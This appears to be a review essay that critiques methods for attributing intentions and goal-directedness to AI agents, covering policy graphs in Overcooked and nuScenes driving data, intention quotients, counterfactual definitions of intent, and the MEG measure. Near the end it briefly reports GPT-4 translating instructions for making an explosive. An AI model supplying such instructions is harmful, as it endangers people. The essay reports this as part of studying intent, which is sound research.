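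The word "interpretable" is also too strong for the first score, which measures only how often the method can give an answer. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did not test whether people understood the answers, and they acknowledge that human studies may be needed.

### Results in Overcooked

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method in five Overcooked kitchens, with agents trained separately for each. They again used 1,500 episodes for each graph. In each kitchen they studied a pair of agents trained together, the human-collaborating agent with its partner, and a baseline in which one agent acted at random.

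They proposed three kinds of desire: to put the first onion in an empty pot, to add an onion to a pot that already has some, and to serve soup. In kitchens with two pots, they defined the first two separately for each pot. Training had rewarded only serving soup, so the desires about onions were guesses about intermediate steps.

The best result came from Random 0, the kitchen divided by a counter. With C = 0.5, the agent on the cooking side of the jointly trained pair had an attributed intention 77% of the time, and the expected intention probability was 91%. In Simple, the agents that specialised in serving soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, though the expected probability was again very high.

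These percentages do not reflect how well the agents played. The jointly trained pair averaged 388 points in Simple, where an observer could explain its soup-serving agent 15% of the time, and 395 in Random 0, where an observer could explain its cook 77% of the time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that the soup-serving agents appeared idle most of the time. Staying out of the way may be sensible in a cramped room with one pot, but it was not on the list of desires.

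The random agent also had a high expected intention probability, because in a few states almost any sequence of actions ends up fulfilling a desire. In Simple, it spent less than 0.1% of its time in these states. An agent can therefore have a high reliability score even when its behaviour has no purpose. Only the attributed probability separated the random agent from the trained ones, so anyone reporting the reliability score should also report the attributed probability.

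### Problems with the reliability score

The expected intention probability is an average of values that are all at least the threshold C, so it cannot fall below C. With C set to 0.5, the 91% in Random 0 should be compared with a minimum possible score of 50%. Raising C removes the lowest values from the average, so the score can only stay the same or rise. Any increase comes from the stricter choice of states, not from a better model of the agent.

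A more serious problem is that the score averages the graph's probabilities that the agent will fulfil its desire, without counting how many intentions the agent actually fulfilled. It therefore measures the confidence of the predictions without checking their accuracy.

The two can differ when the agent's behaviour depends on its past. Suppose a second robot always goes to charge after one failed delivery. On its first trip along the corridor, it reaches the door with probability 0.87. Over many episodes, it still goes from the corridor to the door 80% of the time, delivers on 90% of its visits to the door, and divides its time between the three places exactly as the first robot does. It therefore has the same policy graph as the first robot and the same reliability score of 0.87 at C = 0.5. But it goes on to deliver in only 80% of the moments at which it supposedly intends to. When it is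 back in the corridor after a failed delivery, the graph gives it a 78% chance of delivering, but the real chance is zero because it always goes to charge.

A result from Overcooked suggests that this is a practical concern. In Random 0, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found little difference in intention scores between the human-collaborating agent's graph with the basic description of the state and its graph with the fullest, contrary to their expectation. One would expect the basic description to give much worse scores, because the agent's stand-in scored nothing with it and at least as well as the agent itself with the fullest. A graph can apparently score well on reliability even when it fails completely as a model of how to act in the kitchen.

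Rare states add to the problem. If a state occurs only once in the recordings, the graph gives whatever the agent did there a probability of 1. A detailed description of the agent's situation produces many such states, and in some of them the agent will appear to have a firm intention.

Researchers could remedy this by testing the attributions on behaviour not used to build the graph. For example, they could build it from 1,000 of the 1,500 episodes, attribute intentions in the other 500, and count how many of those intentions the agent fulfilled. Montese describes a similar split for a different score, which measures the probability the graph assigns to actions in unseen driving scenes, but the definitions of the two intention scores do not include one.

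### The hidden time limit

The definition of the intention value also sets no deadline. A robot that wandered through a building at random, with no charger to end the episode, would eventually deliver its parcel. Its intention value would therefore be 1 in every room, the same as for a robot that went straight to the door.

In practice, the cut-off ε prevents this, because the program ignores long, improbable paths. If an agent chooses at random among six actions, any particular sequence of six actions has a probability of about 0.00002, which is already below the usual cut-off. But if an agent takes the expected step 95% of the time, the program can follow the main path for well over a hundred steps. The cut-off therefore limits how far ahead the program looks, and it does so much sooner for erratic agents. This may explain some of the gap between the random agent and the trained agents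 in Overcooked.

The traffic-light example shows how large the effect can be. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that intention scores would favour the description that separates green from the other colours over the one that separates red. The agent's desire is to go up on green. In the red graph, the closest available version is to go up when the light is not red. The light will eventually turn green and the agent will then go up, so by the definition both graphs give an intention value of 1 in every state. With a cut-off of 0.0001, the algorithm gives values of at least 0.998 for the green graph but only about 0.4 for the red graph, where the same outcome is spread over many more paths. The preference for the green graph is correct, but it comes from the cut-off and would disappear if the cut-off were small enough.

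A stated deadline would be easier to defend. An observer could ask for the probability that the robot delivers within 20 steps, which is also closer to what someone waiting for a parcel wants to know.

### Choice and opportunity

A high intention value can mean that the agent steadily pursues a desire, or that its surroundings make the outcome hard to avoid. Montese acknowledges that the definition mixes the two, because it multiplies the agent's choices by the world's responses. A side effect that the agent regularly causes without aiming at it can also have a high value.

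Suppose the delivery robot always sets off for the door, but a blocked corridor diverts it to the charger on 20% of its trips. Another robot has a clear corridor and chooses the charger 20% of the time. Both have an intention value of 0.783 in the corridor, though the first seems much more committed to delivering.

Montese proposes a solution, still in progress, called the "potential intention", which is the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. If both robots could always deliver once they were at the door, the potential intention in the corridor would be 0.8 for the robot with the blocked corridor and 1 for the other. The first robot's intention is close to its maximum, while the second's is well below its own.

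*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) makes a similar comparison but, for agents with perfect knowledge of their environment, accepts only the maximum as evidence of intention. Even the robot with the blocked corridor fails that test, because it sometimes turns back at the door and so reaches only 0.783 when the maximum is 0.8. This seems too strict for learned agents, which often make small mistakes. The size of the shortfall is more informative than a pass-or-fail result.

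### Missing desires and the revision procedure

The attributed intention probability depends heavily on which desires the observer thought of. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say they could have added others, such as picking up an onion when a pot has room, and that "there is no drawback" to doing so. They expect the additions to explain more behaviour without affecting reliability.

That holds for the score of each existing desire but not for the combined scores. Suppose an observer adds the desire "to charge when at the charging station" to the robot's list. The robot always does this, so at C = 0.5 its attributed probability rises from 0.90 to 1.00 and its expected probability from 0.87 to 0.88, although the observer has learned almost nothing. An even emptier desire, such as to take some action, would give any agent perfect scores. A new desire can also lower the combined reliability if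 its value is only just above C in previously unexplained states. Scores are therefore comparable between agents only if the list of desires is the same and fixed in advance.

A list that is too short causes the opposite error. In Random 0, the agents on the ingredient side cannot reach the pots or the serving counter. Every desire on the list involved one or the other, so the method attributed no intentions to these agents, although the team cannot score without them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recognise that the list would need new desires, such as placing an onion or a dish on the counter. Montese and colleagues had the same problem with a car that braked to avoid a collision, because their list contained no desire to avoid obstacles.

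Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that people should still supply the desires. If a program searched for them in the statistics, it could pick up accidental regularities, and someone would then have to work out why the agent would want such a thing. Their answer to missing desires is a revision procedure. The researcher plots the agent's intention values over the course of an episode and looks for two kinds of stretch:

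- Unexplained stretches, in which no intention value reaches the threshold. The agent may have no achievable desire at that point, or the observer may have left the relevant desire off the list.
- Unfulfilled stretches, in which an intention is attributed but the agent drops it or fails to act on it for a long time. A competing desire may have taken priority, the agent may be behaving irrationally, or the graph may be treating two different situations as the same state.

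The researcher then examines these stretches and revises the desires, the description of the states or the agent itself.

They tried this on one episode with the human-collaborating agent in Random 0. Between steps 40 and 70, the agent appeared to intend to cook in both pots before it settled on one. On closer inspection, it was switching between the pots in no particular order. Between steps 200 and 280, it had no attributed intention. Both pots held finished soup, and the agent needed a dish to serve it, but its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead.

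From step 300 to the end, the agent stood next to the serving counter holding soup but did not serve it. Instead, it kept turning and trying to pick up an onion from the counter between the two agents. This situation had never occurred in the recordings used to build the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep that counter clear, because dishes cannot come across when it is full, and that it had never encountered an onion there while carrying soup. They suggest training the agent further on such cases.

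This procedure is useful for finding faults. It helped the researchers find an agent that was stuck and a partner that was blocking it, neither of which a total score would have revealed. Their account of what the agent had learned is still a guess. They could test it by placing the agent next to the serving counter holding soup, once with an onion on the other counter and once without.

The procedure does much less to justify the scores. It flags places where the method has no explanation or where an expected action does not follow, so it misses a wrongly named desire that the agent happens to fulfil regularly. For example, a delivery robot might go to the door because the floor there is warm, and hand over its parcel while it is there. If the observer had named delivering the parcel as the robot's desire, the procedure would not flag the error.

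Revising the desires can also overfit them to the recordings. Montese's first definition of a driver's desire to set off from a stop sign matched the driver's action only 25.6% of the time. Adding a condition about how long the car had been standing raised the match to 35.5%. The new condition is reasonable, since drivers pause to check for traffic. But with enough conditions, an observer could make almost any desire match a fixed set of recordings, so the revised definition needs testing on new ones.

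## Intentions attributed to a self-driving car

In the fullest test of the method on real data, Montese and colleagues applied the intention scores, previously used in a kitchen game, to driving. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore with 1,000 scenes, each about 20 seconds long and containing 40 frames. They could use 830 of the scenes. According to Montese's 2024 thesis, which is based on the same recordings, 150 scenes have no public annotations, 15 lack data from the car's controls, and five record the car's position wrongly.

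The researchers described each frame by eleven features. Five concern the car: its speed, its steering, its position relative to the lane, its progress along the lane, and what it will do at the next intersection. The other six record whether a stop area, crosswalk, traffic light, pedestrian, two-wheeler or other relevant object is in front of the car. NuScenes has no labels for the car's actions, so they inferred these from its speed, acceleration and steering angle.

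They then wrote the desires by hand. The safe ones include keeping to the lane, turning, changing lanes, and braking or stopping for traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The unsafe ones are ignoring a stop sign, a pedestrian or a two-wheeler.

People drove the recorded car, although Montese and colleagues describe it as an autonomous vehicle. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), an account of how the dataset was made, states that expert drivers drove the data-collection cars "non-autonomously". Montese and colleagues therefore attribute intentions to people. Their study can show how the method handles real traffic, but not whether it explains driving software. The task should be easier with people, because they do have intentions. The dataset does not record what the drivers were trying to do, however, so the researchers had nothing to check their attributions against.

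### The scores

The table shows, for a commitment threshold of 0.5, how much of the time an observer can attribute each intention and how likely the driver then is to fulfil it, according to the graph.

| Desire | Attributed | Expected to be fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
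| Brake or stop for a stop sign (daytime scenes) | 2.6% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Montese and colleagues conclude that much of the vehicle's behaviour is interpretable and that the explanations are reliable. They report the same score, 83.6%, for three desires, including braking or stopping near traffic lights. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The figure for stop signs is probably right, because it appears again in a separate table.

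### How much of this is lane keeping

Lane keeping is the only desire on the list that an observer can attribute often. It applies whenever the car is moving forward in the direction of its lane and is not about to turn. The driver fulfils it by going straight, speeding up or slowing down, so there are very few ways to fail. This also makes it a poor explanation, because a driver who brakes for a child and one who accelerates past the child are both keeping their lane.

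The scores depend heavily on the list of desires. Montese's first list did not include lane keeping, and at the same threshold an observer could attribute an intention only about 32% of the time, with an expected fulfilment of 84%. Montese then revised the features and wrote a longer list, in which lane keeping was the desire drivers were most often in a position to fulfil. The scores rose to 81.2% and 95.2%, although the driving was the same. By one estimate Montese cites, 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead.

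Fong and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on planning software. Researchers often use nuScenes to test how well a program plans the car's path over the next three seconds. One program used only the car's own past and present motion, yet it outperformed programs that used cameras, laser scanners or maps. High scores on this dataset are evidently possible without any information about the people and vehicles that a driver might be reacting to. Montese and colleagues report no baseline like the random agent in Overcooked. A useful baseline would be an imaginary driver who keeps the same speed and direction.

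The scores for turning have another weakness. The desire to turn left applies only in states where the feature for the next intersection already has the value "left". NuScenes is not described as containing route plans, and Montese notes that this feature may have no value when a scene ends in the middle of a manoeuvre. The value therefore seems to come from what the car did later, in which case the graph uses information about the turn to predict the turn.

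### What counts as ignoring a stop sign

More than half of the 6.2% for unsafe desires involves stop signs. Under the definitions Montese and colleagues use, a driver moving near a stop sign "approaches" it properly by braking or stopping and "ignores" it by doing anything else. Someone who holds a steady speed for half a second and then brakes has done both within a second. A driver who comes to a complete stop, checks the road and pulls away can also count as ignoring the sign, because the car is then moving near it without braking. The 90.2% therefore doesn't measure how often drivers broke the law.

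The unsafe label does little to separate bad driving from good. Adding the unsafe desires to the safe ones raises the share of time with an attributed intention by only 0.3 percentage points, from 75.4% to 75.7%. So for about 5.9 of the 6.2 percentage points with an unsafe intention, the driver also had a safe one. For instance, a driver who passes a stop sign at a steady speed is both ignoring the sign and keeping to the lane.

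In the thesis, the unsafe total for the same 830 scenes was at most 1.4%. Montese used narrower definitions, under which a driver disregarded a stop sign only by accelerating from a standstill when they should have waited. Under the new definition, disregarding a stop sign alone accounts for 3.2% of the time, so the change in definition probably explains much of the increase. A regulator who compared the two totals without reading the definitions might think the driving had become four times as dangerous.

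The 83.6% score for braking or stopping at stop signs is also easy to misread, because it averages the graph's own probabilities and gives credit for braking later on. Montese and colleagues suggest that the remaining 16.4% are mostly "rolling" stops, in which the driver checks the road without slowing down enough, but that figure is not a count of failed stops. By a more direct measure in the thesis, the driver braked or stopped 45.2% of the time in frames where the car was moving near a stop sign.

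### Traffic lights and pedestrians

NuScenes records where the traffic lights are but not their colour, so Montese and colleagues assume that every light is red. A driver who correctly goes through on green therefore appears to have abandoned an intention to stop. Montese and colleagues acknowledge that green lights probably explain most of the cases where that intention goes unfulfilled. In the thesis, drivers approaching a light at medium or high speed braked only 32.7% of the time, but we can't tell from these data whether that was good or bad driving.

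The intention to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk was attributable 1.0% of the time, or less than three minutes of the 4.6 hours of driving. Montese and colleagues suggest that when it was not fulfilled, the driver may have steered around pedestrians, road workers or police officers directing traffic, or disregarded someone outside the car's lane. They consider it unlikely that anyone was run down. The pedestrian feature records only that a pedestrian is somewhere ahead in the drivable area of the map, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

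The same feature affects the desires to ignore pedestrians. These were rarely attributable, but their expected fulfilment was 85.5% at medium or high speed and 78.9% at low speed. Montese and colleagues write that the intentions are "dangerously fulfilled in most cases", which is too strong. In the thesis, medium speed starts at 4.1 metres per second, or about 15 km/h, so a driver who passes a road worker at a steady 20 km/h with plenty of room counts as ignoring a pedestrian. The score measures how likely the driver is not to brake with a pedestrian in view, and only a closer look at the scene could show whether this was dangerous.

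### No stop-sign intentions at night

Montese and colleagues also built separate graphs for different conditions. Rain made almost no difference to the stop-sign scores. At night, however, both the intention to approach a stop sign properly and the intention to ignore one were attributable 0% of the time. They suggest this could be due to limitations in the vehicle's visual system, errors in the dataset's sign labels, or night-time recordings made in areas without stop signs.

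Both desires are defined for states in which the car is moving near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light, and together they cover every possible action. In any such state, at least one of them must therefore have a probability of 0.5 or more, which meets the threshold. If neither desire ever meets the threshold in the night recordings, those recordings contain no such state.

Poor vision cannot explain this result, because the program looks up stop signs on the dataset's map, which is the same by day and by night, and a person was driving anyway. Montese's advice in the thesis that developers should double-check whether the vehicle can detect stop signs in poor visibility therefore does not follow. Either the night routes had no stop signs or the map lacks the signs along them. The first seems more likely, because only 99 of the 830 scenes were recorded at night and stop signs are uncommon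 even in the daytime scenes. Someone could check by watching the 99 night videos.

### Scene 1084

Scene 1084 illustrates what the explanations are like. The driver joins a main road from a side lane and begins to move to the middle-left lane. When the lane change is nearly complete, another car cuts in from the far left without signalling. The driver brakes almost to a halt, the other car hesitates, and the driver finishes the lane change and continues straight.

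The calculated intentions lagged behind these events. The driver began to change lanes soon after joining the main road, but at frame 14, about seven seconds into the scene, lane keeping still had an intention value of 0.993. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to the map, which lacks a stretch of lane divider that exists on the real road, so the program could not detect that the car was crossing it. Fong and colleagues report that human experts drew these maps under strict quality control, but evidently some gaps remained. Finding one is to the method's credit, although it took a person comparing the graph's output with the recording, because the value of 0.993 did not itself indicate an error.

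By frame 20, the car was almost stationary and the attributed intention was to change lanes to the right, with a value of 0.589, but the driver was moving left. Montese and colleagues interpret the rightward intention as a likely response to the intruding car. It could equally be an error caused by the description of the state, which records that the car is on a divider, moving slowly and pointing straight ahead, with something in front of it, but not which lane the car came from. The value depends on what drivers did whenever that state appeared in the recordings, and there may have been few examples. A graph in the thesis with a similar set of eleven features had 2,153 states, which is about 15 frames per state on average and presumably far fewer for unusual ones.

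The program also produced no good explanation for why the driver braked. Its best explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of increasing that intention by 0.008. Accelerating to the right had a 20% chance of increasing the intention to move right by 0.411, so it made much more sense than braking by the method's own standard.

Anyone watching would say that the driver braked to avoid a crash, but the list contained no desire to avoid collisions. Montese and colleagues recognise this and plan to expand the list. The thesis included two desires to avoid obstacles, but a driver could fulfil them only by steering, so they would not have explained the braking either. Adding a desire "to brake when there is an object ahead" would explain it. However, a driver slowing down behind a queue would then also count as avoiding a collision, unless the features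 recorded how close the object was and how fast the distance was shrinking.

### Later work

Montese returned to this lane change in 2026, in a doctoral consortium paper for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. As an example of an explanation the method might produce, the paper says that the car stopped because it had "a high intention to avoid collisions". The example has no intention value attached, and the 2025 list could not have produced it. Montese's larger aim is to explain how an agent ranks several intentions that it holds at once. In this case, the explanation would be that the car meant to change lanes and stay safe, and put safety first when the other vehicle appeared. Montese also plans to map which intentions help, hinder or have no effect on each other. That could be useful for data like these, in which safe and unsafe intentions often coincide, but the paper reports no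 new results.

*Intention-aware policy graphs for explainable autonomous driving*, a companion conference paper (Montese, Giménez Ábalos and colleagues, 2025), applies the same approach to the same dataset. It presents the explanations as a way to verify whether a vehicle operates within acceptable legal boundaries. An inspector could at most use desires as loosely defined as the ones above to choose which scenes to watch.

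In the main 2025 study, Montese and colleagues did not test the explanations on people, leaving this to future work. Montese's 2026 paper does not report a user study either. The proposed study would measure how the explanations affect non-experts' trust, but not whether the explanations are correct.

To test the method on driving software, researchers would need different recordings. Montese suggests nuPlan, a much larger dataset from the same company that includes the status of traffic lights. According to Fong and colleagues, nuPlan also has a framework for closed-loop simulation, in which a driving program's decisions affect what happens next. Researchers could use it to build a policy graph of a program that chooses the actions itself. They could then run a scene like 1084 with and without the car that cuts in, and see whether the program brakes both times.

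## Telling an aim from a side effect or an accident

An intention value mixes an agent's choices with its circumstances. If a self-driving car has an 80% chance of hitting a pedestrian, its intention value for doing so is 0.8 whether it is steering at them or sliding on ice with its brakes fully on.

### Scope of agency and intention quotient

Montese's potential intention compares an agent's intention value with the highest it could reach. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Filip Cano Córdoba and colleagues use the lowest possible value as well. They also replace their strict rule, which accepts only the maximum, with a scale, because real agents have imperfect sensors and imperfect models of other people.

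The method needs a model of the environment that gives the possible states, the available actions and the probability of each result. From any state s, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates how likely the event is under the agent's own policy, P_π(s). It also calculates the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve, P_min(s) and P_max(s). Two numbers follow:

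Scope of agency: σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

Intention quotient: ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

The scope is how much the agent's choices matter, and the quotient is the agent's position within the range open to it. For example:

| | Car on a dry road | Car on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible chance of a collision | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Chance under the car's own policy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
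| Highest possible chance | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Scope of agency | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Intention quotient | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Intention value from reachability alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The car on the dry road could have cut the risk to 10% but came close to maximising it. The car on ice could have changed the risk by only four percentage points, so its quotient is hardly evidence of intent.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope over a sequence of states, then average the quotient, giving more weight to states with a larger scope. If the average scope is at least 0.5, they count an average quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence that the agent intended the event, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence that it did not. They treat all other results as inconclusive. In the thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba calls these thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests adapting them to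 the standard of proof, which is higher in criminal cases than in civil ones.

The result also depends on which policies count as possible. A car that never moves will hardly ever hit anyone, so the researchers exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Suppose the chance of a collision ranges from 10% to 90% across the remaining policies, and a careful driver's chance is 10%. The driver's quotient is 0. If staying parked were allowed and reduced the risk to zero, the same driver's quotient would be 0.11.

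### The driving experiment

The researchers tested the method on a simulated collision at a crossing. A parked truck hides the pedestrian, part of the road is slippery, and the car hits the pedestrian. For this sequence the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive.

They then generated counterfactual scenarios, in which the car and the pedestrian move as before but the surroundings differ. The truck may be gone, the slippery stretch may be longer or less slippery, and the pedestrian may be more or less cautious about stepping in front of a car. They added these scenarios five at a time. With 21 sequences, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50, just enough for a finding of intention.

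They also compared three driving programs in the same situation. According to the thesis, the first was written to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if possible. The second ignored the pedestrian, and the third drove cautiously.

| Program | Sequences examined | Quotient | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
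| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of no intention |

The results match the way the programs were written. This is a better check than the driving study on nuScenes could offer, because here the researchers knew each program's aim, but it covers only three handwritten programs and one accident. The thesis leaves trained agents and agents with several conflicting intentions to future work, and it does not compare the scores with people's judgements.

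The published definition of a collision also uses "or" where the researchers presumably meant "and". It counts the car as hitting the pedestrian if they are within five metres of each other along the road or across it, which includes a pedestrian 50 metres ahead on the same side of the street.

Cano Córdoba suggests that a middling quotient can indicate negligence or recklessness, as it did for the second program. That reading is risky because an agent that does intend an event may also fall short of the maximum. The thesis gives three possible reasons: the agent's training stopped too early, it was balancing several goals, or it learned in a slightly different environment. A clumsy program that tried to hit the pedestrian and often missed could also score 0.53.

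A high quotient can also come from a false belief. The thesis describes a car that misreads 30 km/h speed-limit signs as 80 and accelerates whenever it enters a slow zone. The car's quotient indicates an intention to speed, though the car is trying to keep to the limit. Cano Córdoba argues that the measure is still useful because, for other road users, this fault is equivalent to intentional speeding. The danger is the same, but an engineer would need to repair the sign reader rather than change the car's goals.

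### The side-effect problem

Even when an outcome is not an accident, it may be a side effect that the agent reliably causes while pursuing something else. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but he does not want that.

Suppose the fire is certain to have both effects, and neither will happen without it. Bob then has an intention quotient of 1 and a scope of 1 for both collecting the insurance and destroying the car. No threshold could separate the two effects, because they always occur together.

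Under counterfactual definitions of intention, Bob intends an outcome of the fire if he would have no reason to start it were that outcome going to happen anyway. If the insurance company were going to pay him regardless, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect the insurance. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed regardless, he would still start the fire for the money, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

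Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned this idea into a calculation. Let EU be the agent's expected utility, a number for how much it values the likely results. An agent that does a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if, for some alternative action a′,

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)

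and no smaller set of outcomes meets this condition. The agent then intends to affect each outcome in the set.

Suppose the insurance money is worth 100 to Bob and losing the garage is worth -40. Starting the fire is then worth 60, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the insurance money were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 60, so he intends to affect the payment. Guaranteeing the destruction of the car would leave the value of doing nothing at 0, so that destruction is a side effect. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also stop him, but guaranteeing the insurance money alone is enough.

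The calculation also works for an agent with two aims. Suppose Bob hates Alice, and the payment and the loss of her car are each worth 50 to him. The fire is again worth 60. Guaranteeing either outcome alone makes doing nothing worth 50, so he would still start the fire. Guaranteeing both makes doing nothing worth 100, so he would not start it. Neither outcome can be dropped from the set, so he intends both. Under a simpler test that guaranteed one outcome at a time, he would count as intending neither.

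### Disagreements between the definitions

An agent can intend to affect an outcome without wanting every result that might follow. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore require the intended result to be the best one the agent considers possible.

Ward and colleagues show that this rule can go wrong. Their example is a program that recommends videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the program, although the program cannot make it happen. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to fall asleep but does not intend the ordinary viewing it causes. Ward and colleagues instead fix particular outcomes in the circumstances where the agent causes them. Under their definition,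 an agent can intend only outcomes it believes it can influence.

Both definitions depend on which variables the model uses to describe the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who pulls the lever intends the man's death if a single variable covers both the hit and the death, but intends the hit and not the death if each has its own variable.

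Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternative actions are considered. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a philanthropist picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and running either programme costs him 1. If the alternatives are the other programme and doing nothing, he intends to support only the schools, because if five schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the programme with more clinics. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer but acknowledge that people may disagree about which alternatives are appropriate.

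Bob didn't intend to destroy the car, but that may not help him in court. Ward and colleagues point out that their definition covers direct intent, where the person wants the outcome. The law also recognizes indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it can indirectly intend to murder the passengers.

### Testing for intention from behaviour

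These definitions require the agent's beliefs and utilities, which nobody can read directly from a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome in the agent's environment and checks whether the agent behaves differently. They prove that this gives the same answer as their original definition if the agent responds optimally to every such change and changes its policy only when it gains from it.

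Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it. They conclude that the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not. They caution that, strictly, the first agent's result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, because nobody could test every combination of outcomes.

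This is good evidence about the two agents' aims. Recordings of the original levels could not have provided it, because in those levels the coin and the end of the level are in the same place. The experiment differs slightly from the one in the definition, because putting a coin in front of an agent makes the coin easy to get but does not guarantee that the agent gets it. A stricter version would award the coin whatever the agent did.

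Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

The test can easily mislead. In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused to translate them when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test's reasoning, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the instructions were for, or shifted its priority from being helpful to avoiding harm. Adding a sentence to a prompt can change much more than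 the outcome it is meant to secure. The aspirin example has the same problem, because the best advice changes once help is coming.

### Goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a goal expressed as a utility function U, it is

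MEG_U(π) = max_π* E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the agent makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm scores the predictions of a model policy π* that pursues U, and the second scores random guessing. For every level of success at U, the set of model policies includes the most random policy that achieves it. The measure uses whichever policy in this set best predicts the agent's decisions, so it does not assume the agent is competent.

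MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model policy that best predicts its behaviour also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the reversed goal predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

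The measure does not solve the side-effect problem by itself. If Bob always burns the garage when Alice's car is beside it, the goals of collecting insurance and destroying the car predict his choice equally well, and each scores 0.69. Suppose the car is elsewhere on half of all nights, and an observer also sees Bob burn the garage on those nights. The insurance goal still scores 0.69, but the car goal's score falls to 0.35 because it gives him no reason to choose either way when the car is elsewhere.

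MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's choices more random, its goal-directedness fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. Goal-directedness with respect to the stated goal fell again, even though they used the best policy for each version. When many policies succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. The scope of agency serves a similar purpose.

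When a program searched for the goal that best predicted the agent, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. Such a search needs limits, because with a flexible enough set of goals, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. The measure also depends on where the agent spends its time, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

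### What each measure requires

| Measure | Knowledge of the environment | Knowledge of the agent | Result for Alice's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention quotient | Full model with probabilities | Its policy | Same score as the insurance |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Causal model | Its beliefs and utilities | Side effect |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural version | Causal model and the ability to change outcomes | Its behaviour before and after the change | Side effect |
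| MacDermott and colleagues | Ability to run other policies in it | Its policy or recordings, and a candidate goal or set of goals | Same score as the insurance, unless the car is sometimes absent |

After a real accident, investigators would have trouble meeting any of these requirements. They might have the car's software and a simulator, which could be enough for the intention quotient if the simulator represented the road accurately. They would not have a list of the car's utilities. The behavioural test seems the most practical way to identify a side effect, if they can rerun the scene and change only one outcome.

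Each method misjudges an incompetent agent in a different way. The agent's quotient is low even for the event it is trying to bring about, and its measured goal-directedness is low because its mistakes look random. In the behavioural test, an agent that fails to notice that the outcome is secure will carry on as before, and an observer will wrongly conclude that it never wanted that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid the problem only by assuming that the agent maximises its expected utility.

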